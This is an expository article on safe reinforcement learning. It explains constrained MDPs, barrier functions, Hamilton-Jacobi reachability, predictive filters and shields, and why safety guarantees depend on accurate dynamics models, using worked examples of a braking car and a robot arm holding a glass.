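# Dynamics models and risk functions in safe reinforcement learning: why they are required and why they are hard to obtain

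## What does a safe reinforcement-learning method have to be told?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score over time. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid harm. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning policies that maximise the expected score in problems where the system must perform reasonably, or respect safety constraints, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" is important because the definition covers both agents that must be safe while they learn and agents that must be safe only once deployed.

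Take a robot arm that has to carry a glass from a sink to a table. At each moment the arm is in a state $s$: the angles and speeds of its joints, the position of the glass, the pressure of the fingers. An action $a$ is a set of motor torques. A transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$. This rule is a fact about the arm and the room, and the agent need not know it. A designer writes the reward $r(s,a)$, which might pay one point when the glass stands on the table and subtract a little for every second that passes. The policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

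$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Together these pieces form a Markov decision process, "Markov" meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Nothing in this set-up protects the glass. The designer could subtract points for each breakage, but the arm would then trade breakages against speed at whatever rate the designer picked. Safe reinforcement learning therefore usually states the danger separately from the reward.

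### Budgets and hard limits

The commonest way to do so is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and call the prevalent formalism of recent years. At each step the agent now receives two numbers, the reward and a cost $c(s,a)$, say 1 whenever the glass strikes something and 0 otherwise. The problem becomes

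$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost budget. Several dangers call for several costs, each with its own budget. Altman showed that when states and actions are finite in number the best policy may have to choose at random between actions, because a mixture can use up the budget exactly where no fixed choice would.

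A common solution method, the Lagrangian method, replaces the budget with a penalty. The algorithm trains the agent on the combined reward $r-\lambda c$, measures the total cost that the resulting policy incurs, and raises the penalty weight $\lambda$ if the total exceeds $d$ or lowers it if the total is below $d$. This requires only a count of the knocks, not a prediction of where the arm will go next, but the algorithm raises $\lambda$ only after the knocks have happened.

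An expected total also conceals how the harm falls across runs. With a budget of 0.1 knocks per run (leaving out the discount), a policy that knocks the glass once in every tenth run is acceptable, and so is one that knocks it ten times in every hundredth. For some dangers an average of this kind is the wrong measure. A robot may let go of a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface, an example from Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and a single release in mid-air ruins the task irreversibly. They formulate state-wise safety as a limit on the cost of every individual transition,

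$$C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le w\quad\text{for every step of every run.}$$

Motor torque is another case: as Kushwaha and colleagues point out, exceeding an actuator's limit even once can damage the hardware for good.

Budgets and state-wise limits are more closely related than they look. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways to write the constraint, from a cap on the expected total cost to a cap that must hold at every step with probability one, and prove how some convert into others. If each failing step has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, the probability that a run contains any failure is at most the expected number of failing steps. A budget of 0.01 therefore means that, on average, at most one run in a hundred contains a failure. The survey also shows that a cap on total cost that every run must stay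 within is equivalent to a per-step rule: the agent tracks how much of the cap remains, and no step's cost may exceed that amount.

For a cost of this kind, then, the two demands are equivalent in theory when the budget is zero. But Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that the standard constrained methods still violate the constraint with a budget of zero. Wachi and colleagues also note that policies under almost-sure constraints usually earn less reward.

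### Failure set and unsafe set

Suppose now that the hand is moving the glass straight towards a wall at 1 metre per second, that it cannot swerve, and that its motors can slow it by at most 2 metres per second every second. Stopping takes $v^2/2a = 0.25$ metres. At 0.20 metres from the wall, the glass is intact and the arm has broken no rule, but it can no longer avoid a collision.

States in which the harm has already happened make up the failure set; here, those in which the glass touches the wall at speed. States from which the agent can no longer avoid failure, whatever it does, make up the unsafe set, which contains the failure set and is generally larger. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this gap as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: actions that appear to violate nothing now can steer a system into states from which catastrophe is unavoidable. (Papers on constrained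 reinforcement learning often write "unsafe states" for what is, in these terms, the failure set.)

Control theory defines the safe region exactly. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of states control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the system inside the set. The largest such set that lies within the constraints is everything outside the unsafe set. An agent that stays in a control-invariant set within the constraints is safe for all future time. Satisfying the constraints at one instant does not guarantee this, because the agent may be 0.20 metres from a wall and unable to avoid hitting it.

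Drawing that line required knowing both that a glass hitting a wall is bad and how quickly the hand can brake. If the glass is heavier and the hand can slow by only 1 metre per second each second, the stopping distance becomes 0.50 metres and the unsafe set doubles in depth, although the failure set stays the same.

Most of safe reinforcement learning relies on two inputs, a dynamics model and a risk function. A dynamics model is a rule, written down or learned, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Schoellig and colleagues write it as $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k,w_k)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action and $w$ is uncontrolled disturbances. The model is an estimate of the transition rule, which is how the system actually moves. A risk function, used here as an umbrella term, specifies what is dangerous and how much danger is allowed. It may be a cost with a budget,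 a risk measure such as the probability that a run ends in failure, or a margin function, which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it, such as the distance to a wall minus a minimum clearance.

The dynamics model predicts what will happen, the risk function defines what must not happen, and either can change without the other. If a robot arm is holding a glass, filling the glass with hot tea leaves the arm's motion almost unchanged but makes tilting the glass a failure. Wet fingers may cause a grip that used to hold to slip, though the same outcomes still count as failures. Schoellig and colleagues observe that in real problems, designers may know the model and the constraints only partly, or not at all.

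### Safety during training and after it

The budgets and limits above apply to a single policy, but a learning agent goes through thousands of policies before its final one, and the early ones are bad. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods whose final policy satisfies the constraints from methods with training-time safety, in which every intermediate policy $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ satisfies them as well.

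Methods that aim only at a safe final policy need fewer assumptions, and they let the agent enter dangerous states during training, so it can explore more widely, which tends to improve its reward. If training takes place in a simulator, a broken glass does no harm. Wachi and colleagues add that an agent trained wholly on recorded data poses no risk while it learns, provided there is enough data, because it doesn't interact with the real system. An arm that learns in a real kitchen has neither safeguard, so it has to be safe from its first movement.

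Here the two inputs become hard to do without. An agent that explores at random, as most basic algorithms do, has to enter a bad state before it can label the state as bad. García and Fernández concluded that in high-risk environments an agent cannot completely avoid undesirable situations without some external knowledge, meaning knowledge that does not come from its own interaction with the system. Their recurring example is a helicopter that learns to hover. It cannot recover on its own after a crash, so it cannot use what it learned from crashing. The argument is informal, and its strength depends on how much an agent can infer about states it has never visited. If nearby states resemble one another, an agent can learn something about an accident from a near miss, but the assumption that they do is itself external knowledge.

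### External knowledge and risk measures

The same survey supplied the field's first taxonomy, and its main division follows from this reasoning. One branch of methods changes what the agent optimises, using the constrained criterion, the worst-case criterion, the risk-sensitive criterion, or others borrowed largely from finance. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger in which the choice of criterion changes which policy is selected. In a problem with three states, one policy earns 311 on average and another earns 310 (each plus the same small discounted term), so ordinary reinforcement learning selects the first. In the worst case, however, the first policy earns 44 and the second still earns 310, so the worst-case criterion selects the second.

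Risk-sensitive criteria reduce this pessimism by subtracting a weighted measure of risk from the expected reward. Variance is a popular measure, but it penalises unexpectedly high rewards as heavily as unexpectedly low ones. Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki instead used the probability that a run ends in an error state, which is much closer to what most people mean by danger.

The other branch keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores. Some of these methods use external knowledge, which can be a starting policy or value estimate, demonstrations from a teacher, or a teacher's advice during learning. Others compute a risk measure during learning and use it to guide exploration. Clement Gehring and Doina Precup's method, for instance, directs the agent towards states where outcomes vary little from what it expected.

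A teacher's external knowledge can help at the first step, but a learned risk measure helps only once the agent has estimated it well. To estimate Geibel and Wysotzki's probability, the agent must visit error states repeatedly, which for the helicopter means repeated crashes. García and Fernández therefore proposed combining the two, with a teacher helping until the risk function is accurate. They also noted that most of the methods they surveyed used no dynamics model, and they called building models an open issue and a key ingredient of progress.

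### What each family of methods assumes

Since 2015, much of the first branch has adopted the constrained criterion, and many methods from control theory, which start with a dynamics model, have entered the field. Many of these methods are safety filters, which check each proposed action and replace any that would lead into the unsafe set. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, divides every such filter into a monitor, which evaluates the proposed command, and an intervention, which substitutes another.

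Reachability methods work backwards from the failure set to find every unsafe state. A barrier function is a function of the state that stays non-negative as long as the actions satisfy a condition computed from the dynamics. Predictive filters search at every step for a route to a region known to be safe. Shields override the learned policy with a backup. Safety critics are learned estimates of how likely or how near failure is after a given action. Learned-model methods estimate the dynamics from data, then use the estimate to plan or to filter actions. The table lists what each family typically assumes, following Zhao and colleagues, Wachi and colleagues, and Schoellig and colleagues.

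| Method family | Known dynamics? | Written risk function? | Safe starting policy? | Failures in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | No | Yes: a cost per step and a budget | No | Yes, the agent learns from them |
| Barrier functions | Yes, usually as equations; some versions learn a correction | Yes: a barrier function that respects the limits | No, but the system must start inside the safe region | None, if model and barrier are right |
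| Reachability | Yes, often with a bound on disturbances | Yes: the failure set | No, but the system must start outside the unsafe set | None, if the model is right |
| Predictive filters | Yes | Yes: limits on states and actions | In part: a controller that holds the system in a small safe region | None, if model and safe region are right |
| Shields | Yes, as equations or a simulator | Yes: limits on states and actions | Yes, in versions that simulate a backup policy | None, if model and backup are right |
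| Safety critics | No | In part: a label for each failure | No, though some pre-train a recovery policy on recorded data | Yes |
| Learned-model methods | No, but often a rough model or a limit on how abruptly the dynamics can change | Usually | Often | From almost none to some, depending on prior knowledge |

Zhao and colleagues call known dynamics white-box when the designer has the equations, and black-box when the designer can only query them, for example through a detailed simulator. A black box is enough to test whether one proposed action leads to an unsafe state on the next step, but it does not by itself reveal the shape of the unsafe set.

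Methods that guarantee no failures do so only under certain assumptions, and surveys disagree about when those assumptions are good enough to call a method safe. RL-CBF, which Richard Cheng and co-workers published in 2019, combines a barrier function with a rough model of the dynamics and a learned correction to that model. Wachi and colleagues classify it as safe both during and after training. Zhao and colleagues classify it as safe only after convergence, and stress that its guarantee depends on the form of the rough model and on the learned correction estimating its own errors accurately. Both classifications are defensible, because the guarantee holds during training if the assumptions do, but that is when the agent has the least data to support them. Schoellig and colleagues list model-free reinforcement learning, which starts with almost no prior knowledge and no knowledge of the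 dynamics, as having no intrinsic guarantee of safety.

Recent work has put more effort into relaxing the need for a known dynamics model than the need for a given risk function. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) is typical. Its algorithm learns the unknown part of a robot's dynamics from data, but a person has to define safe behaviour in advance by writing the constraint $c(x,u)\ge 0$.

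## Why do safety guarantees depend on a dynamics model?

A safety filter has to predict which actions will make a later violation of a constraint such as $c(x,u)\ge 0$ unavoidable. The constraint alone does not show this, and methods with guarantees predict it with a dynamics model.

A car driving towards a wall shows how a safety guarantee depends on a dynamics model. The car is at distance $D$ from the wall and is travelling at $v=20$ metres per second. Its action $a$ is how hard it brakes, in metres per second per second (m/s²), and it fails if it is still moving when it reaches the wall. A learning agent proposes a value of $a$ at every moment, and a filter may replace it. The designer believes that the tyres and the road allow braking of up to $a_{\max}=8$. In the designer's model, the distance falls at rate $v$, the speed falls at rate $a$, and $a$ lies between 0 and 8. On this model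 the car needs $v^2/(2a_{\max})=25$ metres to stop.

### Barrier functions

The obvious quantity to watch is the distance $D$, but $D$ does not work as a barrier function. It falls at rate $v$ whatever the brakes are doing at that instant, so no choice of $a$ can satisfy a limit on how fast it falls. The barrier function has to include the speed:

$$h(D,v)=D-\frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}}.$$

This is the gap that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. It is negative exactly in the unsafe set. The filter then applies one rule, that $h$ must not fall faster than a set multiple of its current value:

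$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha h.$$

When $h$ is large, the rule allows it to fall quickly. As $h$ approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so $h$ cannot become negative.

To apply the rule, the filter has to compute $\dot h$, and it does so from the dynamics:

$$\dot h=-v+\frac{v}{a_{\max}}\,a.$$

At 35 metres from the wall, $h=10$. With a rate constant $\alpha$ of 1 per second, the rule becomes $-20+2.5a\ge -10$, so the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more. The filter would raise a proposed 2 m/s² to 4 and leave a proposed 6 unchanged. If the filter had been active from further back, it would have started to brake gently at 45 metres, where $h=20$.

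The model therefore enters twice, once in the formula for $h$ and again in its rate of change. The same holds in general. For a system $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, the rule reads

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}f(x)+\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}g(x)\,u\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)),$$

and both $f$ and $g$ have to come from somewhere. Because the action appears linearly, the filter can find the permitted action closest to the proposed one by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program, fast enough to repeat at every control step. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), a founding paper of the method, demonstrates this on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

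The car's stopping distance has a textbook formula, but most systems have no such formula, and an $h$ that looks sensible can fail. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at its base keeps upright. The designer wants the angle and the angular speed to stay small, and draws an ellipse around the upright position. The plain ellipse is not a valid barrier function because at its tips, where the rod leans as far as permitted and is momentarily still, no torque has any immediate effect on $h$. An ellipse tilted by an extra term, the product of angle and angular speed, is valid. Both ellipses describe "nearly upright and nearly still" reasonably well, so the designer needs the equations of motion to find out which one works.

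### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Reachability analysis computes the unsafe set, so nobody has to guess a suitable $h$. It starts from a margin function $l(s)$, here simply the distance $D$, and defines $V(s)$ as the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as well as possible from state $s$. That value satisfies

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\,l(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f$ is the dynamics model and $f(s,a)$ is the next state. An equation that defines the value of a state through the values of its successors is a Bellman equation. The Bellman equation for rewards adds up discounted amounts, whereas this one takes a minimum and has no discount, so a crash an hour away lowers $V$ as much as a crash a second away.

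If the car brakes fully from 25 metres away, its speed drops by 4 m/s every half second, and its distance from the wall at each step is 25, 16, 9, 4, 1, 0. The smallest distance is 0, so $V=0$ and the car stops just at the wall. From 24 metres, the distances are 24, 15, 8, 3, 0, −1, where −1 means one metre past the wall. So $V=-1$ even though the current margin is 24 metres, and the car would hit the wall at 4 m/s.

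A computer finds $V$ for all states at once by setting $V=l$ everywhere and then applying the equation to every state repeatedly. After $n$ sweeps, $V$ reflects what can happen in $n$ steps, and the computation ends when the values stop changing. The starting point matters because the undiscounted equation also has false solutions. For example, if no margin is ever below −1000, then $V=-1000$ everywhere satisfies it. The true $V$ is the largest solution, and the sweeps approach it from above when they start from $l$.

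For the car, $V=D-v^2/16$, which is the same function as the barrier method's $h$, but the filters built on $V$ and $h$ behave differently. *Physical AI* describes the least intrusive filter built on $V$, which accepts every proposed action inside the safe region and switches to a safety controller at the boundary. It adds that the switch must start early enough to allow for delays in sensing and in switching. With no delays, this filter would let the car continue at 20 m/s until it was 25 metres from the wall, then brake at 8 m/s².

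This equation uses the dynamics model for every state and every action. If $a_{\max}$ changes from 8 to 5, the value at 25 metres changes from 0 to −15, even though the margin function is unchanged.

The difficulty is that the usual procedure stores $V$ on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 cells per dimension, the car's two dimensions (distance and speed) give 10,000 cells, three dimensions give a million, and six give $10^{12}$. At four bytes per cell, the six-dimensional grid takes up 4 terabytes, and each sweep has to try many actions in every cell. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, so its grid would have $10^{24}$ cells. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) both put the practical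 limit at about five dimensions.

Faster computers help little, because each further dimension multiplies the work by 100. But Chen and Tomlin showed that if a system's parts do not influence one another, the exact answer for the whole can be rebuilt from the answers for the parts. Two independent three-dimensional parts need two grids of a million cells instead of one of $10^{12}$. An arm does not split this way, since moving one joint pushes on the others. DeepReach, the method that *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* builds on, instead approximates $V$ with a neural network. This avoids the grid, but the network can misclassify an unsafe state as safe, so the approximation alone does not guarantee safety.

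### Simulated backup plans

A predictive filter never computes the unsafe set. Before passing on a proposed action, it searches for a plan that begins with that action, or with one as close to it as possible, and ends somewhere known to be safe:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\|a_0-a_{\text{proposed}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1}=f(s_i,a_i),\quad s_i\ \text{within the limits},\quad s_T\in S_f.$$

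The set $S_f$ is a small region where some simple controller can keep the system indefinitely. In the car example, $S_f$ contains the states where the car is stopped in front of the wall. The filter executes only $a_0$ and then plans again.

Suppose the car is 35 metres away, the filter plans every half second, and the agent proposes not to brake. Half a second later the car would be at 25 metres, still travelling at 20 m/s, and full braking from there would stop it at the wall. The filter therefore has a plan and accepts the proposal. At the next step the agent again proposes not to brake. That would take the car to 15 metres, too close to stop before the wall, so the filter rejects the proposal and brakes.

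If the model is exact, the guarantee follows by induction. Whenever the filter has a valid plan and carries out the first step, the rest of the plan is still valid at the next step, so a safe action is always available. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) introduced this design, with a rule that if the search finds no new plan, the filter follows the rest of the last valid one until the system reaches the safe region. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) mentions a variant in which the plan may also end in states the system has already visited safely.

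A predictive filter moves the computation from before the run to during it. According to Schoellig and colleagues, a reachability filter only looks up a stored value while running, whereas a predictive filter solves a planning problem with $T$ stages at every step. They also note that this problem is nonconvex for nonlinear dynamics, so in practice a solver can get stuck or run out of time. The filter also applies the model $T$ times in a row, starting each prediction from the previous one, so a small error in $f$ can grow along the plan.

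Model predictive shielding is a related method that takes less computation because it skips the search. It simulates one fixed backup policy, such as "brake fully", and checks whether that policy reaches safety from the next state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares it with two similar designs, backup barrier functions and gatekeeper, by the set of states in which each filter does not intervene. That set depends heavily on the backup policy. If the car's backup policy brakes at only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so the filter will intervene 50 metres from an obstacle even though the tyres could stop the car in half that distance.

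### Shields and simulators

When states and actions are discrete, the corresponding tool is a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield from a written safety rule and an abstraction of the environment. The abstraction is a coarse model with finitely many states that lists what may happen next without giving probabilities.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw between 0 and 1. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for three seconds to limit wear. The agent must learn to run the tank with little energy, without being told how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. Alshiekh and colleagues combine the rule and the abstraction into a game with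 602 states, in which the environment picks the next water level from those the abstraction allows and the shield picks the valve setting. Solving the game yields every state from which the shield can avoid violations forever, and the shield then blocks any action that could lead out of that set. For example, the agent may not open the valve above 93 litres, because if nobody drew water, three seconds at 2 litres per second would add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from 94.

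The abstraction can be much simpler than the real environment, and here it omits the heater, but it must include everything the real environment might do. The proof of correctness makes this condition explicit. If the tank ever does something the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won and the shield has no further requirements to meet. If the inflow were actually 3 litres per second, a shield that followed all its rules could open the valve at 93 litres and flood the floor.

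None of these methods strictly needs equations. *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2021) replaces them with queries to a simulator. Its algorithm tries actions further and further from the proposed one, in several directions, until the simulator predicts a safe outcome. It then narrows in on the boundary between safe and unsafe actions by repeated halving. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the algorithm caused no safety violations and earned about 95% of the reward of other safe-learning methods. "Model-free" here means only that the method needs no equations. The simulator is still a dynamics model, and the rule for designing the barrier still requires the robot's top speed and maximum braking.

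### A wrong braking limit

Suppose rain has reduced the car's maximum braking deceleration to 5 m/s². The car now needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but the filters still use 8 m/s². The reachability filter therefore starts full braking only 25 metres from the wall, and the car hits it at $\sqrt{400-2\times5\times25}$, about 12 m/s.

The barrier filter does better because it starts braking at 45 metres, but it brakes gently at first. The car passes its real point of no return at about 38 metres, when $h$ is still 14 metres. By the time the filter commands more than 5 m/s², the car is 23 metres from the wall and travelling at over 16 m/s, and it crashes at about 6 m/s. The filter's calculation gives no warning until the brakes fall short.

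Alan and colleagues tested a safety filter on a full-size truck following a lead vehicle at 16 m/s. The filter used a barrier function that required a minimum gap based on both vehicles' speeds. When the lead vehicle braked hard, the filter kept the required gap in simulation but consistently failed to do so on the real truck. The experimenters fed the truck a recording of the lead vehicle's motion so that they could repeat the run exactly. The filter failed because the truck braked later than commanded, and the model had omitted the engine and brake dynamics that caused this delay. Commanded and actual acceleration differed by up to around 4 m/s². When the team added the recorded error to the simulation, the simulated truck also failed to keep the required gap.

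The usual remedy is to give the filter a range in place of a single number. If the road allows somewhere between 5 and 8 m/s², the filter has to keep the car safe for every value in between, and so it plans for 5 and brakes at 40 metres. The car is then safe on wet and dry roads alike, but on a dry road it stops 15 metres earlier than it needed to. Reachability expresses the same idea as a game against an opponent who chooses the worst disturbance $w$ from a permitted set:

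$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\,l(s),\ \max_a\min_w V\big(f(s,a,w)\big)\Big\}.$$

Robust barrier functions include the disturbance in the condition on $\dot h$, and robust predictive filters tighten the limits along the plan. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial, describes the method's guarantees as holding under bounded disturbances. The designer has to supply the bound. The guarantee won't apply on a frozen road unless the designer widens the range to include ice at 2 m/s², and the car must then start braking 100 metres from the wall in all weather.

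Alan and colleagues measured this trade-off in their truck experiments. They assumed an error of up to 4.5 m/s² and added a term that makes the truck brake earlier, with two adjustable parameters that set how cautious it is. They tried nine settings, three runs each, and measured how far beyond the intended 25 metres the truck stayed behind the lead vehicle in steady driving. Five settings kept the required gap. The smallest increase among those five was 4.3 metres, while the most cautious setting added 25 metres, doubling the distance. The four settings that failed added 3.5 metres or less.

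Even the successful settings had a weaker guarantee than the one claimed for the original filter. With one of them, the truck never broke the distance limit in the experiments, but the proof guaranteed only that it would come no more than 4.4 metres too close. That guarantee also depended on an error bound that the team had estimated from measurements. This kind of result is probably typical.

Data can narrow the range. *Safe Learning in Robotics* describes a scheme that starts with a wide set of possible disturbances and shrinks it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error bar for each prediction. The filter becomes less cautious as evidence comes in. But in the car example, braking is the only way to measure grip, and the most informative test is to brake as hard as possible.

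A correct $f$ is not enough if the filter applies it to the wrong state. The requirements *Physical AI* lists for a filter include fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. In the example, a distance reading that is half a second old is wrong by 10 metres. A car that appears to be 25 metres from the wall is really 15 metres away, and even on a dry road with perfect brakes it hits the wall at nearly 13 m/s, slightly faster than in the rain.

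### Does filtering spoil the learning?

Some researchers also object to filters because an agent that cannot try dangerous actions may learn a worse policy. An agent that has no information about the filter may keep proposing the same unsafe action and being overridden, so that the system switches abruptly back and forth between two controllers. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe both concerns and prove that, with the right filter, neither limits what the agent can eventually achieve.

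The right filter is a "perfect" one, which always outputs a safe action and never alters an action that is already safe. An action is safe in state $s$ if every next state it could lead to lies in $\Omega^*$, the set of all states outside the unsafe set. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent may propose any action and the filter corrects unsafe ones without telling the agent. The theorem states that no policy tried during training ever leaves $\Omega^*$, that any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges here, and that the best policy in the filtered environment, run with the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best policy that never leaves $\Omega^*$.

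The proof uses the fact that a perfect filter maps the set of all actions onto the set of safe actions. Choosing the best proposal and then filtering it therefore gives the same result as choosing the best safe action directly. The two problems have the same Bellman equation for rewards, so they have the same solution. The agent may still propose unsafe actions after training, because they earn the same reward once the filter corrects them, so the filter has to stay in place. Alshiekh and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about shields that correct actions.

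The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and does not change over time. It also assumes that every training run starts inside $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the dynamics nor the rewards change. Under these conditions, the theorem answers the objection in principle, but the rest of the field is struggling to obtain a perfect filter. Building one requires knowing the exact boundary of the unsafe set, which requires knowing the true dynamics.

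The experiments were more encouraging, even though they used imperfect filters. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal between pillars and to drive fast around a circle inside walls, two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The robot's observations have 40 or more dimensions, far too many for a grid, so the team used reinforcement learning in the simulator to obtain a fallback policy and an estimate of $V$. One filter relied on the estimate and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two unfiltered baselines. The other simulated the fallback policy for up to 100 steps before accepting an action, and it had no violations across five repetitions of each task. With both filters, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the baselines. On the circle task, the simulating filter also sped up learning considerably, presumably because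 the agent spent less time crashing.

This set-up made the problem easier in several ways. The count of violations covers only the training of the task policy, for which the team compared methods at 100,000 or 150,000 steps. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps in simulation, where crashes did no damage. The filter tested its plans in a simulator while the agent was also training in simulation, so the results do not show what happens when the model's predictions are wrong. The robot could also stay safe by stopping, which a helicopter in flight cannot do.

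In the car example, a filter that assumes a braking limit of 8 m/s² on a wet road is unsafe, so the first part of the theorem fails. A filter that assumes 5 m/s² on a dry road is safe, but it overrules the agent at 40 metres, when the agent could safely have carried on. The agent can still learn the best policy this filter permits, but if the task rewards a quick arrival, it will never find a better policy that is also safe. To get both safety and the full reward, the designer has to know the braking limit exactly, and the limit must not change from day to day.

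## Why is an accurate dynamics model hard to obtain?

A braking limit is a single number that an engineer can measure on a test track. A kitchen robot's model must cover much more, including what happens when a finger touches a glass, how a wet towel folds, whether the kettle is full, and where the person at the sink will step next, so engineers usually simplify it. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) notes that practitioners typically work with imperfect, low-dimensional models, and that a controller designed with such a model can lose its guarantees on the real system.

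### Contact and soft objects

Motion through free air follows smooth equations, but contact introduces thresholds. Suppose two fingers hold a 300-gram glass, which weighs about 2.9 newtons, and each finger presses with 4 newtons. Friction can then support at most $8\mu$ newtons, where the friction coefficient $\mu$ depends on the two surfaces. The glass stays put if $\mu=0.5$, when the limit is 4 newtons, but slides out if $\mu=0.35$, when the limit is 2.8 newtons. The threshold is about $\mu=0.37$, and the glass is equally still at 0.38 and 0.5. A robot that has held the glass a thousand times without a slip has therefore learned only that $\mu$ was above the threshold each time.

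Contact also requires many sets of equations, because each point where the hand might touch something can be separated, sticking or sliding, and each combination has its own equations of motion. Ten possible contact points give $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, combinations. When a finger strikes the table, its velocity also changes almost instantly, but the usual barrier condition assumes that the state changes smoothly.

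Soft objects are also hard to model because their states are large. A rigid arm with six joints has a state of 12 numbers, while a towel represented as a 30 by 30 grid of points, each with a three-dimensional position and velocity, has 5,400. The designer must also supply the towel's stiffness and its friction against itself. Grid-based reachability becomes impractical at about five dimensions, so the designer has to compress the state before using it to compute an unsafe set.

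Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that deriving a simplified model from physics requires a thorough understanding of the system and several rounds of testing. Their alternative, demonstrated on a quadcopter, simulates an approximate model from many starting states, records which ones turn out safe, and learns to compress the full state into a few numbers. But a safe state and an unsafe one can compress to the same point, so the method assigns each point a probability of being safe. A supervisor hands control to a corrective controller when that probability falls to a chosen threshold. The compression makes the problem tractable, but the supervisor has to rely on an estimated probability, whereas exact reachability would determine whether each state is safe.

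### Parameters that change

Even when a model's equations are right, their parameters can change over time. Gear friction varies with temperature and wear, a motor weakens as its battery drains, and picking up an object changes a robot arm's payload, which affects how quickly the arm can stop.

When a robot arm lifts a heavy bottle, the safe region computed for its empty hand is no longer correct, and recomputing it may take too long. Shih, Meier and Rai cite a reachability computation that took three days for a four-dimensional system in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*. They instead use simulation to train a safety policy that takes the physical parameters as an extra input. While the robot runs, their method simulates this policy under several plausible parameter values. It permits any action if the predicted safety margin is large enough, and otherwise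 the safety policy takes over. The method then updates its estimate of the parameters after each observed movement.

In simulation, this method avoided obstacles more reliably than a safe set computed for the nominal parameters, especially on a three-link arm. Shih and colleagues restricted the uncertainty to the links' masses, inertias and centres of mass, and based the training range on how uncertain they expected those values to be. Varying these parameters can represent the added weight of a heavy bottle, but may not represent the slack in a worn gearbox, which may require a term that the equations lack.

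### Hidden states and other people

A dynamics model needs the current state as its input, but a robot has only sensor readings. An opaque kettle looks the same full or empty, but a full one responds differently to a sudden stop than an empty one. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of dynamics models learned from observations, gives the hypothetical case of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path, the planner may select that path, and a delay in execution may leave too little time to stop. This could happen even if the model's prediction is correct for the robot's estimated state.

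Memory of past observations helps only if the model keeps the right information. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that matters for safety. For example, if a robot earns one point for each cup of tea it delivers, whether the tea is hot or cold, a model trained only to predict reward can discard the temperature.

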